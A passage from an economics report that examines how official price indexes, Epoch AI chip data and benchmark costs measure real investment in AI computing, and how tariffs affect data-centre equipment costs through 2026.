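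Before 1985, BEA assumed that computer prices never changed. That year it adopted a hedonic index developed with IBM. BLS now does most of the quality adjustment when it compiles its price indexes. It uses hedonic models for some products, and for others it asks manufacturers how much an added feature cost them.

### Chained dollars

BEA then combines computers with everything else businesses buy. Until 1996 it valued all quantities at the prices of a single base year. This overstated growth after the base year, because computers kept getting cheaper and the old prices gave them too much weight. BEA now calculates growth between each period and the next using the prices of both, and links the results into a chain. It expresses the chain in the dollars of a reference year, currently 2017.

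A simple economy with two goods shows how this works:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 in year-1 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 100 at $1,000 = $100,000 | 400 at $500 = $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Desks | 1,000 at $100 = $100,000 | 1,000 at $100 = $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $300,000 | $447,000 |

At year-1 prices, total purchases rise from $200,000 to $500,000, a factor of 2.5. At year-2 prices, the first year's goods would have cost $150,000 and the second year's cost $300,000, a factor of 2. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two factors, known as the Fisher index:

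√(2.5 × 2) = 2.236

The chained total is therefore 2.236 × $200,000, or about $447,000, although the components add up to $500,000. That sum values every computer at the old price of $1,000, while the chained total also reflects the new price of $500.

The real components of GDP don't sum to real GDP, so dividing real computer investment by real GDP does not give a meaningful share. In 1995, for example, businesses spent about $66 billion on computers, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. In 2017 dollars this is about $6 billion, because computers were so much cheaper by 2017. Shares of the economy have to be calculated from nominal figures. BEA also publishes each component's contribution to real GDP growth, and these contributions do sum to the total. A contribution is roughly the component's real growth multiplied by its share of nominal spending.

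### The computer price index since 1959

BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers and peripheral equipment (such as printers and storage devices) was 813,997 in 1959, with 2017 set to 100. Taken literally, this means that $100 of computing equipment in 2017 would have cost about $814,000 in 1959. No one could have bought such equipment in 1959 at any price, so the figure is the product of many small comparisons between one year's models and the next year's.

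| Period | Index at start | Index at end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1995 | 813,997 | 1,065 | −16.8% |
| 1995–2000 | 1,065 | 317 | −21.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 317 | 108.4 | −10.2% |
| 2010–2020 | 108.4 | 96.3 | −1.2% |
| 2020–2025 | 96.3 | 103.7 | +1.5% |

The steep decline had largely ended by 2010, long before the AI boom. The index reached its low in 2020, was 97.8 in 2021 and has risen slowly since. These figures date from April 2026. BEA's annual update in September opened the figures from 2021 onwards to revision, so the latest values may differ slightly.

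Deflating computer investment no longer raises its measured growth, because official computer prices have stopped falling. Between 1995 and 2000, prices fell so much that real investment rose more than fivefold while nominal investment rose by only 56%. Between 2020 and 2025, prices rose slightly, so real investment grew by a factor of 2.0 and nominal investment by a factor of 2.1.

### Nominal and real growth up to the third quarter of 2026

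The nominal growth rates for 2025 and early 2026 in the table below come from the April 2026 edition of BEA's *Private fixed investment*, and the real ones from the May edition of BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment*. Dividing one by the other gives the implied change in price. For the year to the first quarter of 2026 the calculation is

1.733 ÷ 1.654 = 1.048

or a rise of 4.8%. The quarterly version of BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* gives 5.0%, and the small difference comes from the different publication dates.

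| Year to | Nominal growth | Real growth | Implied price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 34.6% | 33.8% | +0.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 44.5% | 42.3% | +1.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 49.7% | 46.3% | +2.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 74.8% | 71.7% | +1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 65.4% | +4.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | about 62% | 47–52% | +7–10% |

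The last row combines several BEA figures. In the third quarter of 2026, real investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*), and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Multiplying the two growth factors (1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554) gives nominal growth at an annual rate of 55%, or nearly 12% within the quarter. Spending was running at $406 billion a year in the second quarter, so it reached an annual rate of about $454 billion in the third, 62% more than a year earlier.

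Prices rose by about 7% over the year to the third quarter if they were flat in the second quarter, and by about 10% if they kept rising at the pace of the quarters on either side. The higher figure is more plausible because contract prices for server memory rose by more than half in the second quarter. With a price rise of about 10%, real growth would be 47%.

These estimates are approximate because the second-quarter level predates the September update and the third-quarter growth rates come from BEA's first estimate; the next is due on 23 December. Even so, real growth has clearly slowed more than nominal growth since the start of the year, and price increases now account for 10 to 15 percentage points of nominal growth.

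### Evidence that the index misses price falls

For more than a decade, a group of economists has argued that official indexes understate how fast computing equipment gets cheaper. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel examined microprocessors, the main processing chips in PCs and servers. The producer price index for these chips had almost stopped falling by the early 2010s, although each generation was still much faster than the last.

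Byrne, Oliner and Sichel traced the problem to a change in how Intel, the dominant maker, set its prices. Intel used to cut an older chip's list price when a faster one came out, so the matched-model method picked up the improvement. From the mid-2000s, Intel mostly left older list prices unchanged. Their preferred hedonic index used only the prices of newly released chips and related them to measured performance. It fell by more than 40% a year between the late 2000s and 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10% a year.

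Microprocessors are mostly parts of other products, so their index does not directly deflate business investment in computers. Byrne and Corrado studied finished equipment in *ICT Asset Prices* (2017), combining research studies and industry data into new price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software. These indexes also fell faster than the official ones. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2018), which they wrote with Sichel, found that Amazon's quality-adjusted prices for rented computing power fell by about 7% a year between 2009 and 2016, while BEA's computer index fell by 1.7% a year. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study of chips because rental prices also reflect electricity costs, profit margins and competition between cloud companies.

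In 2018 BLS responded to part of the criticism by introducing a hedonic method for microprocessors that uses performance benchmarks. But the AI boom depends mainly on accelerators such as Nvidia's, which companies largely import, often inside finished servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) warns that statistical agencies may struggle to price these servers because buyers often use confidential long-term contracts, customs categories lump AI servers with ordinary equipment, and performance changes quickly between generations.

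The official price index could cause a large error in measured real computer investment. In 2025, nominal computer investment grew by 51% and the index rose by 1.6%, so measured real investment grew by 49%. AI chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 33% a year. If these chips made up half of computer investment and the official index was right about the other half, the overall price would have fallen by 16% and real investment would have grown by about 80%.

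That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that a chip twice as fast is worth twice as much. Buyers usually pay less than double for double the speed, which is why b was below 1 in the server example. Still, the official price index rose in a year when the performance of new AI chips was improving rapidly, which is hard to explain unless the index missed some of the improvement.

### Whether the index lags the 2026 price increases

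The opposite error is also possible. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for server DRAM nearly doubled, but BEA's computer index rose by only 3.3%. A small rise was partly to be expected, since memory is only one component and buyers were still receiving machines ordered at older prices. Manufacturers also take time to change their prices. Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15–25% only in June, the Associated Press reported (Rugaber 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*).

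Other official indexes rose faster. Prices of imported computers and parts rose 7.8% over the year to the first quarter, according to BEA's *Imports of goods*, compared with 5.0% for business computers. The import category includes loose components, which probably explains some of the difference. Consumer prices for video and information processing equipment fell 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019 but were up 12.2% through July 2026, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysed these prices and considers AI demand a bigger cause of the increase than tariffs. The consumer index also covers televisions, so it is only a rough guide to what businesses pay.

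A calculation using memory's share of costs gives a better idea of how much the index may have missed. Suppose memory made up 15% of the price of business computers in the third quarter of 2025, and its average price then doubled. Memory would now make up 26% of the price, close to Deloitte's estimate that it accounts for a quarter of the cost of parts in some AI server racks. If sellers passed on the extra cost and nothing else changed, computers would be 15% more expensive. For the index to have risen by only 7–10%, the price of everything else in the machine must have fallen by 6–10% after quality adjustment.

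An improvement of that size is normal for computer hardware, but the official index had not shown one close to it for years. The index therefore probably understated the 2026 price increase, unless suppliers absorbed much of the cost. If prices rose 15%, real growth over the year to the third quarter would be about 40% instead of 47–52%.

Hedonic adjustment could add to the lag. If manufacturers respond to the shortage by putting less memory in each machine, BLS has to count the change as a loss of quality. A model estimated before prices rose would undervalue the missing memory and so understate the price increase. BLS can correct some errors because producer price indexes remain open to revision for four months after publication, but it can incorporate late company reports more easily than it can fix an outdated model.

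The two errors work in opposite directions and can occur together. The missed improvements in performance accumulate, so over several years they probably outweigh the underestimate of component costs and cause official figures to understate real investment in computers during the AI boom. For 2026 alone, the underestimate of component costs may offset much of this error.

### What imports do to the contribution to GDP

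High real investment does not necessarily mean high GDP growth, because much of the equipment is imported. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy measured how much of US growth in 2025 came from technology investment. BEA has no separate category for AI, so they used its figures for computers, other information processing equipment and software, then subtracted imports of technology products.

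Their figures below are for investment before subtracting imports. Growth is real and annualised, so 103.7% means a rise of about 19.5% within the quarter. The number in brackets is the contribution, in percentage points, to the growth of total private fixed investment.

| | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 103.7% (2.8) | 61.7% (2.2) | 46.1% (1.9) |
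| Other information processing equipment | 42.5% (2.4) | −12.7% (−0.9) | −13.7% (−1.0) |
| Software | 18.8% (2.4) | 26.6% (3.3) | 3.1% (0.4) |
| All three | 36.1% (7.6) | 19.7% (4.5) | 5.4% (1.3) |
| Total private fixed investment | 7.1% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

In every quarter, the three categories contributed more than all the growth in private investment, so other investment shrank overall. Several commentators used figures like these to credit AI with nearly all US growth. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software.

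Subtracting imports makes the contribution to GDP growth much smaller. In the first quarter, it falls from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.8%, and 0.2 points in the third, when GDP grew at 4.3%. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the three quarters.

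The timing of imports makes the quarterly figures less reliable than the average. Computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025, when businesses were stocking up before new tariffs. Some of those machines probably went into warehouses, and BEA counts them as inventories until a business installs them. Subtracting all the imports from that quarter's investment understates investment's contribution in that quarter and overstates it in later ones.

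Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the output of technology industries directly, which includes the services they sell as well as the equipment they buy. By this measure, the industries contributed 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. The estimate covers much ordinary computing as well as AI, so it is an upper limit on AI's direct contribution. It also includes the income from running data centres, which the investment figures leave out. Carpinelli and colleagues expect this income to add about as much to GDP as the original investment, since they estimate that a fully used AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year.

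Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. By the third quarter of 2026, the negative contribution of these imports had cancelled out almost all of the direct contribution of the investment. The investment figure excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour, so the full contribution was probably still positive.

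Imports also limit how much errors in computer prices distort real GDP. If BEA overstates the price of an imported server, it understates real investment and real imports by about the same amount, so the errors cancel. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf similarly found in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) that errors in hardware prices affected measured productivity less after 2004 than before, because the United States was making less of the hardware itself.

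The errors cancel completely only if BEA uses the same price index for investment and imports. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, its import index for computers rose 2.8 percentage points more than its investment index. Computer investment ran at an annual rate of $384 billion that quarter. If half of it was imported, the mismatch would be worth about $5 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of GDP. Errors in computer prices therefore have little effect on measured GDP, but can change the estimated growth in the quantity of computers by tens of percentage points.

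## Computing power per dollar

Counting the computing power that money buys avoids most of the difficulties of a computer price index. Epoch AI did this for AI chips in 2026. It found that from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average inflation-adjusted dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). In current dollars the rate was 45%, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.69). BEA's computer price index, also in current dollars, rose slightly over the same period.

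### How the estimate works

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For each chip, Epoch AI estimates how many units the maker sold each quarter, what one unit cost and how fast it could compute.

Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI uses reported transactions, statements by executives and the value of large orders to estimate what buyers paid when each chip began shipping in volume. It uses that price for every quarter, except for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which it groups together and prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those chips Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

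Chip speeds need to be adjusted for number length because a chip computes faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI multiplies the peak speed by the number of bits, which gives about 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second in both cases. A chipmaker therefore can't make a chip look twice as fast by quoting its speed for a shorter format.

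The formula for each quarter is

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The table below applies it to the fourth quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's published figures. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying it by spending gives the performance bought, measured in billions of dollars' worth of H100s.

| Chip | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Performance bought |
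|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| All chips | 60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

Google's TPU v6e provided by far the most computing power per dollar, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending. Nvidia's chips accounted for most of the rest, so the average is close to their figures.

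### Why adjusting for inflation raises the rate

Adjusting capex for inflation lowers its growth, but adjusting performance per dollar raises it, because the dollars are on the bottom of the fraction. A dollar in early 2023 was worth about $1.08 in the money of late 2025. The H100's price of $30,000 in 2023 therefore becomes about $32,400, and its performance per dollar relative to 2025 is

26,000 ÷ 32,400 = 0.80

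Without the inflation adjustment, the starting figure would be 0.87. The adjustment lowers it, which makes the rise to 2025 steeper. With consumer prices rising by about 2.8% a year, annual growth of 45% in nominal terms becomes 49% in real terms (1.45 × 1.028 = 1.49).

Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts a similar series for inflation on the ground that comparing nominal figures from different years makes little sense. That is too strong for AI chips, because the adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate itself. It matters more that capex and performance per dollar are measured in the same kind of dollars. If capex is in current dollars, the nominal rate of 45% is the right one to use, because the 49% rate would count almost three percentage points of inflation a year as additional computing power.

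### Progress in steps

Performance per dollar rose unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The averages below come from applying the formula to Epoch AI's figures for each quarter.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
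|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year comes from a trend line fitted to all 12 quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%. The data are flat at first and then rise steeply, so the trend line starts at about 0.71, well below the actual figure of 0.92. Neither rate is a good guide to any single year, since chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the gain in 2025 was 91%.

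Comparing the H100 with the GB300 shows where the improvement came from. The GB300's peak performance is about 60,000 trillion bit-operations a second, 3.8 times the H100's. Its performance per dollar is 2.33 times as high, which implies a price of about $42,000, or 1.63 times the H100's:

3.8 ÷ 1.63 = 2.33

The newer chip costs more than the H100, but the same performance costs 57% less. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only 25% in almost three years, because of a lower price and general inflation. A statistician who tracked only the H100, as the matched-model method does, would have missed most of the improvement.

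### What the estimate leaves out

Peak speed is the speed on the specification sheet. A chip's actual speed also depends on its software, memory and connections to other chips. The choice of number format affects the results, even after the adjustment for bits. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 8-bit numbers. Using its 8-bit speed would lower the average for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.3 to 1.9 and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%. Many companies run models in 4-bit formats, so the higher figure is reasonable for them. Our World in Data uses 32-bit speed, which leaves out the extra speed chips reach on shorter numbers.

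The low prices assigned to Google's and Amazon's chips make their computing power per dollar look higher than it would be for an outside buyer, who would also have to pay the designer's profit. Even doubling the prices of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 would lower the average by only about 5% in the last quarter of 2025.

A larger omission is everything around the chip. Epoch AI's prices exclude the rest of the server, the network and the building. Its figures add up to $196 billion of chip sales worldwide in 2025, compared with capex of nearly $500 billion by five hyperscalers alone. Even if those five had bought every chip, chips would have been only about 40% of their spending. The computing power that a company gets from its whole budget is

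performance per capex dollar = performance per chip dollar × chips' share of capex

so it grows by 45% a year only if that share stays the same.

### Prices in 2026

The series ends in 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Adding 2026 at the same fixed prices would also miss the year's price increases. SemiAnalysis thought the price of Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, could rise by 20%. That would reduce the chip's performance per dollar by 17%.

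Spending on other equipment may also have taken a growing part of the budget. Nvidia's share of the largest cloud companies' capex fell from 33.2% to 26.8% by June 2026, and its chips would have needed to offer 24% more performance per dollar to offset that fall (33.2 ÷ 26.8 = 1.24). Some of the fall probably reflects a move to Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would raise performance per dollar.

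Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21), but computing power per dollar improved only if the average price rose by less than that.

Total figures allow a rough check. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the capex of the four largest hyperscalers grew by 84%. If chip sales kept to their trend, computing power per dollar of capex rose by 36%:

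2.5 ÷ 1.84 = 1.36

Using TrendForce's forecast that nine cloud companies would increase their capex by 106% in 2026 gives a 21% increase in performance per dollar. Both results are uncertain because the 2.5 is an average over several years and both groups' capex includes much besides chips. Still, performance per dollar probably kept rising in 2026, but much more slowly than in 2025. Growth in average performance per dollar had almost stopped by the end of 2025, when Blackwell already accounted for four-fifths of chip spending and buyers had little left to gain by switching to it.

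Companies that rent chips may see a different trend. The rent covers electricity and the owner's profit as well as the chip, and it can rise when chips are scarce even if their purchase price is unchanged. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A GB300 has 3.8 times the peak performance, so it is better value at any rent below $7.60. If a shortage raises both rents by 30%, the GB300 is still better value, but renters get 23% less computing per dollar than before. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) warned of such a shortage. Demand for AI output seemed to be growing about 10 times a year, while capacity was growing 3.4 times. The demand figure is highly uncertain because it counts output from small and large models alike.

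### Whole servers and a different deflator

Epoch AI also publishes a series that includes the cost of the server. When each new chip came out, Nvidia sold it in an eight-chip server called a DGX, and Epoch divides the price of that server at the time by eight. The result covers the connections between the chips as well as the chips. But the series includes only leading hardware at its release, so it doesn't measure what the average buyer got.

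This second series uses a different deflator, a producer price index for the data industry, to convert prices to their October 2022 level. Adjusting by the consumer price index shows how much computing power one gets by giving up a fixed amount of other consumption. The industry index assumes that the relevant inflation is in the prices data businesses charge. This makes sense for comparing hardware costs with what these businesses earn from each sale. But if they pass on savings from cheaper computing, the index rises more slowly or falls, and the adjustment removes some of the improvement that the series is meant to measure.

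Using an own-price deflator for AI chips would remove all of it. Such an index would fall by 31% a year, and the real growth in performance per dollar would be

1.45 × 0.69 = 1.00

or none at all. Performance per dollar is already an own-price deflator turned upside down. A general deflator is therefore the better choice for this purpose, and an own-price deflator should be kept for spending.

### Capacity to run AI agents

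Peak speed is also a poor measure of how many AI agents a chip can run. NVIDIA cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that one agent request uses 15 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as ordinary chat. The model has to keep the earlier text of each session in memory while it works.

In its May article, Epoch AI worked through the example of Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The rack first reads the user's text, which mainly requires calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. At 576 terabytes a second, this takes

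500 ÷ 576,000 = 0.0009 seconds

One fetch from memory can serve many users at once. With few users, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In Epoch AI's example, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, calculation speed becomes the limit on output only above about 870 simultaneous users.

A chip can therefore gain peak speed without running agents any more cheaply. A GB300 rack calculates 50% faster than a GB200 rack on 4-bit numbers, but both read memory at the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, which uses prices surveyed in July 2026, found that running agents on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 10% more on the related B300 chip than on the older B200. A buyer who relied on peak performance per dollar would have expected a clear saving. The comparison covers only one model, and the two chips ran different software, so other tests may favour the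 B300.

Across all chips, capacity to run agents has grown faster than peak speed. Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agent capacity rose 4.6-fold, while computing capacity for 8-bit numbers rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing capacity could thus support 77% more agent work than a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77). The index Li used, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), combines calculation speed with memory and communication between chips.

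The gap is much larger than Epoch AI expected in May. Its model then had memory speed growing 4.1-fold a year and computing speed 3.4-fold, and Epoch concluded that capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests. Some of the difference may come from the change in method.

Tests of individual systems show even larger gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 simultaneous agents for each GB300 chip and 1.4 for each H200, a ratio of 41. At the prices implied by Epoch AI's figures, that is about 25 times as many agents per dollar, compared with 2.33 times the peak performance. The test behind such figures, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts only agents served above a minimum speed. An older system that runs several agents just below that speed gets almost no credit for that work,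 so a ratio this large shouldn't be applied to all uses of the chips.

The amount of work one agent represents also varies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many agents could run on hardware produced from 2025 to 2027, counting each continuously running session as one agent. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching models changes the count more than several years of chip improvements would.

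### The cost of a given test score

Holding the quality of the answers constant avoids this problem. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year:

1 ÷ 0.53⁴ = 12.7

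On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the subject and on how long models have been able to reach that score. Costs fell by a factor of 7–10 a year for games and 16–19 a year for mathematics. Just after a model first reached a score, the cost was falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate was 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

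*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline, with the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falling by a factor of 5–10 a year from April 2024 to late 2025. The estimate comes from regressing the cost of running a benchmark on the date and the score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all models included, the decline was almost half as fast. On GPQA Diamond, the decline ranged from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest-scoring group of models to 31 for the highest-scoring.

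Better chips explain only a small part of these declines. If hardware gives 1.45 times as much performance per dollar each year, the remaining factor in Roodman and Bye's estimate is

13 ÷ 1.45 = 9

This covers smaller and more efficient models, better software and lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress by looking only at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and then removing the fall in hardware prices. They attributed about a threefold annual price decline to better algorithms. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out in response to Roodman and Bye that some of the rest may come from AI companies selling below cost.

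Total spending does not necessarily fall when answers get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed constant or rose, because people wanted better results and the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Choosing a unit

Peak performance per dollar is the best of these measures for estimating how much hardware the boom has produced, because it depends only on the chips and what buyers paid for them. It also suits estimates of the computing power available for training, because training depends more on calculation than running agents does. Agent capacity is more useful for judging whether data centres can keep up with demand, provided the model and the minimum speed stay the same. A business deciding whether to use AI for a task instead needs to know the cost of an acceptable result. Benchmark costs are an incomplete guide to this,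 since they leave out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

Using the wrong unit to deflate capex can produce absurd results. Combining the 84% growth in the four largest hyperscalers' capex with the 13-fold fall in the cost of a benchmark score would give

1.84 × 13 = 24

times as much real investment. Most of that increase would come from better models and software, which the companies did not obtain by buying servers, and which also made their older machines more productive.

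## Tariffs, the dollar and the cost of imported equipment

Most servers in American data centres come from abroad, so tariffs and exchange rates can change what a company pays for the same machine. In November 2025, nearly $42 billion of computers and computer parts, more than 16% of all goods imports, entered the United States free of tariffs, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas (2026). The vast majority came from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia.

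Because of this exemption, tariffs have probably added only a few per cent to the cost of an American data centre. The dollar's fall in 2025 added perhaps another 1%, and more than half of that fall had reversed by November 2026.

### How a tariff enters capex

US importers count the duty they pay as part of the cost of equipment, so a company that imports a server for $100,000 and pays a 10% duty records $110,000 of capex. The official import price index excludes duties, so the duty does not raise it. An analyst who divides the $110,000 by this index will therefore count the same server as 10% more real investment.

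The error is the same if the supplier bears the tariff. Suppose the supplier cuts its price to $90,909, so that the total with the $9,091 duty is still $100,000. The buyer's cost hasn't changed, but the import price index has fallen by 9%, so dividing spending by the index overstates real investment by 10%, as before. To avoid the error, a statistician has to add the duty to the import price.

Pass-through is the share of the tariff that reaches the buyer. It is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. The effect on the cost of a whole project is

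added cost = import share × effective tariff rate × pass-through

The import share is the value of imported goods divided by the project's total cost before duty. The effective tariff rate is the duty paid divided by the value of those goods, and exemptions can keep it far below the announced rate. If imports make up half of a project's pre-duty cost, the effective rate is 10%, and suppliers absorb a fifth of the duty, tariffs raise the project's cost by 4% (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.04).

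### Tariffs from April 2025 to December 2026

| In force from | Measure | Rate | Data-centre equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Emergency-powers tariffs by country, until 24 February 2026 | 10% or more | Computers, chips and solid-state drives exempt |
| 4 June 2025 | Steel and aluminium, previously at 25% | 50% | Covers building materials and metal in some equipment |
| 1 August 2025 | Semi-finished copper and products made largely of copper | 50% | Covers some wiring and pipes |
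| 15 January 2026 | Certain advanced AI chips | 25% | Exempt if for use in US data centres |
| 24 February 2026 | Temporary general tariff, until 24 July | 10% | Earlier exemptions largely kept |
| 6 April 2026 | New rules for the metals tariffs | Several tiers | Duty generally on a product's full value |
| 24 July 2026 | Forced-labour tariffs on 60 economies | 10–12.5% | Earlier exemptions largely kept |
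| Proposed 25 November 2026 | Excess-capacity tariffs on 14 economies | Ceilings of up to 35% | Not in force |

President Trump imposed the country tariffs of April 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and within days exempted computers, semiconductors and solid-state drives. Chinese products still faced a separate emergency tariff, and Chinese semiconductors had also been subject to a 50% duty since January 2025, as JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* explains. These duties had little effect on AI servers, whose main chips come from Taiwan.

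In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers act doesn't allow a president to impose tariffs. According to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, the government ended those tariffs on 24 February and brought in a temporary 10% tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. When that tariff expired on 24 July, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) replaced it with duties on 60 economies, saying they had failed to ban imports made with forced labour.

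US Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE* (2026) lists the new rates. The extra duty is 10% on goods from Malaysia and Mexico, and 12.5% on goods from China, Thailand and Vietnam. For goods from Taiwan, the new duty and the ordinary customs duty total 10%, and for goods from South Korea and Japan they total 12.5%, unless the ordinary duty alone is higher. Mexican goods that qualify for duty-free entry under the North American trade agreement remain exempt, which helps companies that assemble servers in Mexico.

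Servers almost certainly kept their tariff exemption. The law firm Steptoe found in *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026) that the government had largely carried the earlier exemptions forward. The Global Electronics Association (2026), an industry group, said that USTR had kept the exemptions it proposed in June and added chipmaking equipment. JETRO lists computers and electronics among the exemptions from a separate tariff on Brazil, and notes that the list closely resembles those for the temporary 10% tariff and the earlier emergency-powers tariff on Brazil.

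The court's ruling therefore changed little for server buyers, who had mostly not paid the tariffs it struck down. It had more effect on the tariffs' legal basis. Steptoe considers the July duties harder to overturn because the law behind them explicitly authorises tariffs and USTR investigated and held hearings first.

### The tariff on AI chips

A separate 25% tariff applies to advanced AI chips and some products that contain them. The proclamation, Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on a law that allows tariffs for national security. It exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses.

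The duty falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States to buyers elsewhere. Exporters with new permission to sell advanced chips to China will have to pay it, according to a legal analysis that the electronics trade body ECIA reproduces. Importers can normally reclaim some duties when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules this out. The duty therefore adds $7,500 to the cost of a $30,000 chip shipped from Taiwan to China through the United States, but nothing to the cost of the same chip in a Virginia data centre.

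The proclamation also sets out a second phase. The commerce secretary recommended broader tariffs on semiconductors after trade negotiations end, at a "significant" rate and with relief for companies that invest in American production. The secretary had to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to change the existing tariff.

### Duties paid and purchases brought forward

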